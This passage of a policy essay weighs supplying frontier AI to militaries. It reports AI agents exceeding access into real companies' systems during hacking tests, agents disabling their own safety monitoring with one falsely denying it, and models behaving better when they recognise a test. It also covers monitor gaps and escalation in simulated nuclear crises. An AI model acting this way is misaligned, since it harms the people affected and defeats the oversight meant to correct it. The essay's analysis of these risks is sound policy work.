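Lock-in would probably require far more automation than any government had in 2026, including machines that could do most of the work of an army and a police force. But supporters of equipping governments can't dismiss lock-in for that reason, because premise 1 assumes that AI of roughly this power is coming soon. A locked-in government would still need new chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Netherlands, so other democracies would have some leverage even over an American government that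 had escaped its domestic checks, at least until it could make its own chips.

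## Misaligned and unreliable models in classified military systems

A government with honest leaders and strong domestic checks could still cause a catastrophe with frontier AI if the AI failed. An unreliable model makes mistakes, such as labelling an ambulance as a missile launcher. A misaligned model may be highly competent but pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Premise 5 is about how governments behave, so it doesn't rule out either failure. The developers' argument also needs the premise that the models will do what their users intend.

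### Access, secrecy and speed

Military systems can give a model access to target lists, intelligence files and the networks that connect weapons, so a mistake that would usually lose money or cause embarrassment in an office can kill people. Access also makes misalignment more dangerous, because an agent that the Pentagon has installed on a classified network can reach military secrets without having to break in.

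When a commercial model misbehaves, customers complain, researchers try to reproduce the fault and journalists write about it. On a classified network, only people with clearances see the fault, and describing it to anyone else may be a crime. Even Anthropic, which develops Claude, can't see the prompts Claude receives on these networks.

Speed weakens human review. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 20 of them are wrong. Five officers working ten hours each have three minutes per target. If they would catch 90 percent of the errors with an hour per target but only 30 percent with three minutes, they miss 14 wrong targets instead of 2. These numbers are invented, but weak review is a familiar problem in aviation and medicine, where people check a machine less carefully once it has usually been right.

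A promise to keep humans responsible doesn't solve this, because an officer can be responsible for a strike that he had only three minutes to check. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's agreement requires "human responsibility for the use of force".

### What is known about targeting and planning

Amodei has confirmed that the Pentagon used Claude for operational planning, but the claim that Claude helped pick targets in Iran comes from press reports. "Identifying targets" could mean anything from sorting satellite reports to ranking buildings for attack, and the public doesn't know how many of the model's suggestions officers accepted or how many were wrong. There is no public evidence that a language model has chosen and attacked a target by itself.

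Outsiders can't be sure which agencies may use which model. One person interviewed by The Intercept (2026) pointed out that excluding the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence analysis for the Iran war, but doubted that the contract excluded those agencies.

### The request for models that seldom refuse

A model's training to refuse some requests is one of the few safeguards that remain after a developer hands over a copy. In September 2026 The Intercept published a contract document that would have weakened that safeguard. The document listed "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", among the things OpenAI was to test and refine.

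OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that the company rejected it and that the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon also says the wording is in no active contract with OpenAI. These statements may be true, but the records give some reason for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document with this wording was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said the correct version would follow later. The February 27 agreement has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of the section's text.

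According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for such models. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also have a milder meaning, since a military can't use a model that won't discuss weapons. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes, which an air force may lawfully want to do.

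A refusal rate doesn't distinguish good refusals from bad ones. For example, a model might refuse 490 lawful requests and 10 unlawful ones out of 10,000. If an engineer cut its refusals from 500 to 50, it might still refuse all 10 unlawful requests or none of them. A contract could require testers to measure the two kinds of refusal separately, but the clause that The Intercept published did not.

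Competition also encourages developers to remove refusals. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI at first offered the military ChatGPT with its usual safeguards. Anthropic's leaders worried that the military would use models where they were unreliable or could endanger lives.

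### How agents misbehaved in 2026

The best-known failure of the year was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but Claude models did similar things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

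The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access during the tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

The testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that the public versions carry, so these cases do not show that the models were trying to seize power. But a military hacking unit would make the same request and would probably want the same safeguards off, so the tests are more relevant to Cyber Command than to an ordinary office.

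In October OpenAI described two troubling cases in which its AI agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do this, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that the company did not rank the cases among its most severe.

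So far, agents have been bad at hiding what they do. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points out that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. It links to a case where an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the run ended about two and a half hours after that. This is a fairly good result for a software company, but an agent inside an air defence network could do a great deal of harm in that time. Because logs are useless if an agent can alter them, Rein wants developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

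### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

During 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but has escaped notice is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something did go wrong. Anthropic is more confident in the safeguards for internal use than in those for customer use, which it calls only "somewhat likely" to work.

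METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not ask for any cuts.

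This matters for the Pentagon because some parts of Anthropic's argument don't apply to a classified network. Anthropic can't monitor Claude there, so its monitoring gives no reassurance. Claude's limited ability is still reassuring, because a model too weak to carry out a long deception elsewhere is too weak to do so on a classified network. But this reassurance will fade as models improve, and premises 1 and 4 assume that governments will have far more powerful models.

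Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass the test. She concludes that safety standards can't rest on private judgments and that companies should publish their evidence.

AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October a METR team began to receive the same sort of access as Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had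 found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could tell readers about the redactions. Nobody has published a comparable review of AI agents on the Pentagon's classified networks, where even the existence of a failure can be secret.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, which are now long obsolete, run eight simulated nations. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

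*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a richer experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in a crisis. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

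| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a leader only 14 times, so in the last column 7 percent is one case and 14 percent is two. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions, but both times it reached all-out war through a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

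No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from minor ones to complete surrender. Opponents reduced their aggression only 25 percent of the time after nuclear threats or strikes.

The most useful finding for a military buyer is that GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when games had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and it used nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its seats. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its matches against the others. A tester who saw only the games without deadlines would have approved it as a cautious model. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

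Such games can't show how likely a model is to start a war. Payne told the models to act as leaders of rival powers, one of them described as risk-tolerant, in a contest with a winner and no real deaths. A model may treat this as fiction or a board game, both of which are common in its training text. Nobody has proposed giving a language model a president's authority to launch, and summarising intelligence for a general is a different task. No humans played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts. Newer models may also behave differently. The experiment does show that a model's behaviour in calm conditions poorly predicts its behaviour under pressure, when officers would have the least time to question its advice.

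### Sagan on hidden near misses

To study how well military organisations learn from their own accidents, the political scientist Scott Sagan searched declassified records for accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some scholars believed that a well-run organisation could handle dangerous technology safely through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that small faults in complex, fast-moving systems would sometimes combine in unforeseen ways. Sagan expected the nuclear record to support the first view, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found a good deal of support for Perrow's.

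Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators took the simulation for a real attack. The Claude incidents involved the opposite error, because Claude's instructions described a real network as a simulation.

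Backup systems can create new dangers. In 1968 an American bomber crashed near the radar station at Thule, Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs aboard. One of the bomber's jobs was to confirm whether an enemy had destroyed the station. If a bomb had exploded there, the explosion could have looked like the attack the crew were watching for. A second AI system that monitors the first could likewise raise a false alarm or shut down a working defence.

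Sagan argued that secrecy and self-interest then kept the lessons from spreading. An officer who reports a near miss may lose a promotion, a command that admits one may lose money or authority, and outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. Developers have similar incentives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that Anthropic told Congress its hacking incidents were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that statement, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. Outside critics helped bring this about, and they could do so because Anthropic had published an account of the incidents. The Pentagon would have no duty to publish one.

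### Testing rules, human error and refusals

The Pentagon can fairly answer that it tests weapons before using them. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for realistic testing, senior review of many such systems and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An installed model also stays the same until someone replaces it, so testers can examine the exact version that soldiers will use. But the directive covers weapons, so a language model that helps draw up a target list can fall outside it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic says it may have underestimated this.

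People make fatal mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the plane was diving towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. An AI model that flagged the discrepancy might have saved everyone. In 2003, however, an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait misidentified a British jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Whether AI reduces such errors depends on the task. A fair comparison would require officers' error rates with and without the model, which the military has not published.

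Refusal at a critical moment is also a hazard, and the D.C. Circuit was right to worry about models shutting down. A missile defence crew has no time to deal with a model that refuses a request because it contains the word "kill". But an officer who gets a refusal knows to use another method, whereas a confident wrong answer gives no warning. When there is time for another method, a model that sometimes refuses is less dangerous than one that is sometimes confidently wrong. When there isn't, as in missile defence, it is better to use narrower software with predictable behaviour and keep language models out of the decision.

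### Could military use make models safer?

Military customers might make frontier AI safer in some ways. They insist on strong protection against spies, which would make it harder for another state to steal a model. A network closed to the internet would have prevented the incidents in which agents attacked outside companies. Armed forces can also fund reliability research, and they have a strong reason to do so because their own soldiers can die when equipment fails.

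Nuclear weapons did become safer under military control. The United States fitted many of them with coded locks in the 1960s. After bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968, it stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air and developed explosives that were less likely to detonate in a fire or crash. The crashes scattered plutonium on the territory of friendly countries, so the United States could not hide them. When a model misreads an intercepted message, there is no wreckage, and the officers who acted on its reading may never find out that it was wrong.

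Developers could get most of the security benefits without supplying the military by protecting their own data centres better and accepting government testing before release. Learning from failures on classified networks would take a separate arrangement. Investigators with security clearances, independent of the command using the model, could examine its logs, report to Congress and send the developer a description of each fault without the operational details. The Pentagon would have to give the investigators roughly the access that Anthropic now gives METR.

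## Weighing an autocratic rival's dominance against misuse at home

Supporters of equipping governments mostly fear a dictatorship abroad, and critics mostly fear one at home. A developer's decision whether to sign a particular contract should depend on how much the contract changes the chance of each. Describing either catastrophe at length doesn't help with that decision, because both sound bad enough to justify almost anything.

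### The sum

The comparison can be written as a sum:

**Net benefit = (*r* × *R*) + *D* − (*h* × *H*) − *A***

- *r* is the fall in the chance that an autocratic rival comes to dominate the democracies, and *R* is how bad that would be.
- *D* is the defensive gain, meaning the harm avoided from cyberattacks, pandemics and the like. It leaves out a rival's bid for dominance, which *r* already covers.
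- *h* is the rise in the chance that someone seizes lasting power at home, suddenly or by degrees, and *H* is how bad that would be.
- *A* is the expected harm from added accidents, including a misaligned model escaping control inside a military system.

Both *r* and *h* are changes caused by one decision. If a rival's chance of dominance is 20 percent both before and after the contract, the first term is zero, however terrible that dominance would be. Likewise, a real danger of a self-coup is no reason to refuse a contract for army payroll software that doesn't increase that danger.

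Suppose the Pentagon wants a new model for defensive work (scanning its own networks, analysing foreign attacks) and for military and intelligence operations. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that dictatorship by a foreign rival and dictatorship at home would each be a loss of 100 points. Lowering the chance of the rival's dominance by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth 0.002 × 100 = 0.20 points.

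| Term | Defensive work | Adding operations | Whole contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less chance of a rival's dominance | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Defensive gains | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| More chance of a seizure at home | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Added accidents | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| **Net benefit** | **+0.11** | **−0.01** | **+0.10** |

The whole contract is better than no contract, but a contract for defensive work alone would be slightly better still. A supporter who adds up all the benefits of government AI can therefore be right that the whole contract is worth signing over nothing, yet still be wrong about the disputed part.

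The break-even point for the whole contract is *h* = (*r* × *R* + *D* − *A*) / *H*, or 0.2 percentage points, twice the assumed rise. For operations alone, it is 0.08 points, just under the assumed rise of 0.09. The second calculation excludes defensive gains because the developer can have them without supplying operations. If the two dictatorships are equally bad and accidents are a minor cost, the answer depends on whether operational use changes *r* more than it changes *h*.

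If another company would supply an equally good model on the same terms within weeks, the developer's choice matters less, because its benefits and harms both shrink by about the same proportion. A harmful contract could become beneficial on balance only if the other company would be more careless.

### Published estimates

The best-known estimate of the risk of misuse at home comes from Tom Davidson, an author of the Forethought study of AI-enabled coups. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he put the chance of such a coup in the United States at 10 percent and called the number "very made up". The notes to another interview, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give a 10 percent estimate for the next 30 years.

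Davidson reasoned that a few companies will probably build superintelligent AI, and that its use will be controlled either by the government or by the companies' chief executives, who would face few checks. He thought it less likely that a company leader would do something egregious and that the plan would work technically, and he gave each step a 40 percent chance. Together these give 16 percent, which he treated as roughly 10. While explaining this, he wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a head of government could also attempt such a plan.

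His figure therefore includes many coups that have nothing to do with a Pentagon contract. Suppose the executive accounts for half of the 10 percent, and a contract raises that half by one-fiftieth. The total would rise by 0.1 percentage points, as in the example, but there is no evidence for the one-fiftieth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that at least three will. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay at about two, China and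 Russia.

"Rapid" here means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, which is close to what premise 1 assumes. A supporter who relies on premise 1 should therefore take the 25 percent estimate seriously. But the estimate covers the effects of rapid progress through job losses and propaganda as well as police work, and some of these effects would occur even if no developer sold a model to a government.

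On accidents, the median expert in the same survey gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Most such events would be far smaller than the catastrophes at issue here.

The developers' argument depends most on the probability that an autocratic rival will dominate, for which there is the least published evidence. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations, mostly from North America. Forty-six percent expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54 percent expected dozens. Dominance by one autocracy is less plausible in a world with dozens,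 but the survey gives no probability of such dominance. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, assumes that human-level AI exists or is imminent and uses "informed speculation" to explore how it could shift power between Washington and Beijing.

### Is a dictatorship equally bad wherever it begins?

*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people might live fairly well in a world run by the Chinese Communist Party. The author thinks such a world would still miss most of what was possible, because open societies are better at noticing their moral mistakes, such as the way they once treated women or now treat animals. The author cites Taiwan as evidence that the difference comes from the system of government and not from Chinese culture.

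Openness is a good reason to prefer a democratic America to the Chinese Communist Party, but not to prefer an American dictatorship, which would have lost it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI* defends American control by pointing to voters, the free press, the judiciary and nonprofits, but anyone who seized lasting power in Washington would already have overcome them.

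Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* notes that anyone who decides to take over is probably less moral than average. We should therefore picture an American dictator as someone willing to destroy the Constitution rather than as a typical president with more power.

Davidson gives a reason to think a dictatorship in the United States could be worse for the rest of the world than one elsewhere. He told AXRP that power in America is spread among many groups, some of which are committed to democracy and trade and think well of countries such as Britain. American companies also compete to sell AI abroad, which lowers prices. A single ruler could force these companies to charge extortionate prices and pursue only American interests. That ruler would start with the world's strongest AI, whereas a rival would first have to catch up. If *H* were twice *R*, the net benefit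 of the whole contract in the example would fall to zero.

A defender can reply that an American dictatorship might not last. Citizens would remember free elections, the states have their own courts and officials, and the ruler would have to build much of the surveillance system that China already has. This lowers *H* unless AI has made recovery impossible. But Chinese dominance might be incomplete, since several democracies have nuclear weapons. For the United States, it is reasonable to start by treating the two outcomes as equally bad. For a small democracy such as Estonia, *H* is lower, because a dictator there could ruin citizens' lives but could not dominate other countries.

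### How close is a rival to dominance?

Situational Awareness makes the strongest claim, that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance over those who don't". Even if this is true, China could dominate the democracies in this way only if it had superintelligence and they did not. In late 2026, American models are months ahead of China's and are backed by far more computing power.

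*China won't win the AI race*, another LessWrong essay, adds some evidence that China is not sprinting. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion. Adding $56 billion, the highest estimate the author found for Chinese government funding, still leaves China's total at less than a quarter of American private investment. Beijing also turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban on selling them, apparently to protect China's chip industry. The author suggests that a party obsessed with control might stop a dangerous model sooner than Washington would, but concedes that officials in such systems often hide problems, as they did at Chernobyl.

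One reader of that essay replied that most of the strategic gains may come from industrial automation, where China has a better chance. Bauschard's point about robots and factories suggests that this is the more worrying possibility, and it affects which contracts are useful. He argues that an AI lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, as when one country can launch cyberattacks that the other cannot detect, counter or recover from. By that test, a model that speeds up the design of drone defences might noticeably lower the chance of a rival's dominance, while one that helps headquarters staff summarise reports would hardly change it.

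For one more general-purpose contract in late 2026, *r* is probably small because the Pentagon already has several suppliers. As models improve, *r* could grow, but so could *h*.

### Fear of a rival as a reason to suspend checks

The example treats the two dangers as separate, but governments often cite an outside threat when they weaken domestic checks. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75 percent. If a country's chance of erosion were normally 4 percent a year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 7 percent.

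Emergencies may not cause all of this, because a leader who already wants more power is more likely to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

Leaders can also use exceptional powers without a nationwide emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019 through emergency measures followed by a constitutional change, and has restricted civil liberties under counterterrorism laws. Michael Brenes and Van Jackson argue that rivalry with China is already harming democracy in the United States because it makes dissent suspect, encourages the profiling of Chinese Americans and moves public money from social welfare to defence (Sinica, *Michael Brenes and Van Jackson*).

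Developers who stress the Chinese threat to justify military contracts may therefore raise the risk of misuse at home before anyone uses a model. But a war would threaten domestic checks on government far more than warnings about China do. The United States interned Japanese Americans after the attack on Pearl Harbor, for example. If military AI deters a war, it also protects domestic checks.

It is uncertain whether equipping democracies with frontier AI would deter an autocratic rival. Current Affairs criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look like aggression to another, which then arms itself in response. Davidson adds that a country whose leader has seized power would probably become more aggressive. A rise in *h*, the risk of misuse at home, can therefore frighten other countries into arming, which gives the leader another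 excuse. A realistic estimate has to change the terms together, which makes a confident answer in either direction harder to justify.

### Four positions

| Position | Who comes closest to it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Equip fully | Situational Awareness; the Pentagon | Existing checks keep the danger at home small |
| Equip with limits | Amodei; OpenAI | Someone can enforce the limits against the executive |
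| Equip for defence and testing only | Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, as a preference | Operational use adds little protection, or too much danger |
| Hold back until law catches up | Current Affairs, which wants international rules | A rival won't gain a decisive advantage in the meantime |

The case for fully equipping democratic governments with frontier AI is strongest in a war, when delay could do the most harm and nobody wants to negotiate contract terms. The case for making this a permanent rule is weak because it doesn't account for the possibility that AI will do a growing share of the state's work, with no people involved who could refuse to do it.

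Amodei and OpenAI want to keep most of the military benefit while using limits to keep *h* low. The success of this approach depends on enforcement, and Anthropic's exclusion in 2026 was discouraging.

No leading developer has chosen to supply only defence and testing. Barak, the OpenAI researcher, personally holds a view close to that position. He would rather the industry worked on science, healthcare, education or even ordinary commercial products before anything involving weapons or spying, and would prefer another company to do that work if somebody has to. He still defends OpenAI's contract, and wants deployment to begin with the least risky and most familiar uses.

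The obvious objection to a defence-only contract is that defensive and offensive uses are hard to separate. A model used to analyse intercepted messages for warnings of an attack can also be used to plan one, and a developer that can't see a classified network won't know which is happening. But some tasks are plainly defensive, such as scanning the Pentagon's own software for flaws or checking a water company's control systems. A developer could start with those and leave intelligence analysis until an outside inspector could examine the logs.

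Current Affairs opposes supplying the US military at all and wants Washington to work with China and the United Nations on common rules. Waiting for legislation is appealing when the contract's benefit is small and a mistake would be hard to reverse. But a company that waits alone changes little, and Congress may take years. The position makes more sense as a demand on the government, which could bind every supplier, than as advice to one developer.

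### Measures that would change the sum

Some safeguards could lower *h* without lowering *r* much. In the example, if they halved the danger from operational use from 0.09 to 0.045, adding operations would produce a net gain of 0.035 instead of a net loss of 0.01. The dispute over equipping governments is therefore partly about whether such safeguards would work.

Amodei proposes a right to AI as good as the government's. He thinks lawmakers or courts could base it on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions, on due process, or on the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer. A defendant with a good model could answer a thousand pages of allegations overnight, and giving defendants this access would not weaken the defence against China.

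As worded, the right covers only the AI that the government may use in the action itself. An agency could therefore choose its targets with its best model and then use a weaker one in court, entitling the defendant only to the weaker one. Equal access for courts and congressional committees would help too, but advice has limits. Davidson points out that opponents can't load their own AI onto military robots that the government controls. In an automated agency, their AI could make recommendations but would have no legal authority to act. Equal access therefore does more against unfair prosecutions than against armed force.

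Under a proposal called "law-following AI", developers would train government models to obey the law over any individual, including the president. This could restore some of the protection that human officials provide by refusing unlawful orders. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that military systems have safeguards against taking part in coups, including principles against attacking civilians and a requirement that several people independently authorise extreme actions.

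The difficulty is deciding what the law is. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, joked that he was only 90 percent sure the US Air Force was constitutional, because the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. In a crisis, a president's lawyers might call an order lawful while a court called it illegal, as happened with surveillance after 2001. Somebody has to settle in advance whose reading of the law the model follows, because the safeguard would offer little protection if the model followed the executive's.

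Filan also worried about too much obedience to law. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a nuanced rule of obedience might lock in too much, and gave the example of California declaring independence illegally with broad public support. An automated army would have to back one side, so whoever trained it would have decided a constitutional question before anyone voted on it. That is a strong reason to have this debate before automating the army.

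Law-following models would help most against a sudden self-coup, when the orders are plainly illegal, and much less against democratic backsliding, because the leader can change the law first. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. To guard against this, a law would have to forbid retraining the installed model without a court's or legislature's knowledge, and independent testers would have to check that nobody had done it.

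Davidson proposes having two companies train models separately and check each other's models for hidden loyalties. One company's model might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. If each model had an independent 5 percent chance of secretly serving its maker, the chance that both did would be 0.25 percent.

That arithmetic holds for a rogue company but not for a president who openly orders both suppliers to make their models obedient. Davidson himself thinks a handful of companies might be in a weak position to resist such a demand, as Anthropic's exclusion suggests. Having several suppliers lowers the danger at home only if the law sets the same minimum limits for all of them, so that the executive can't choose the most compliant one. Davidson expects several companies under such rules to be safer than a single government project.

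The most ambitious measure would put the strongest military models under multinational control, so that no single leader could redirect them. For example, changing a model's instructions for domestic use might require approval from officials in three allied countries. The coalition Amodei proposes would not go this far.

Joint control would be slow in a war, and few governments would let foreigners block their use of a weapon. More than 80 percent of the experts in Brandt and Segal's survey expect little coherence in global AI governance by 2035. An international body strong enough to restrain a superpower would also be worth taking over. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of how dictatorships might become permanent, warns that institutions built to prevent misuse of technology could centralise power that a totalitarian leader might then seize. A narrower arrangement among allies, in which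 each could inspect the others' systems but not command them, would carry less of that risk, and governments would be more likely to accept it.
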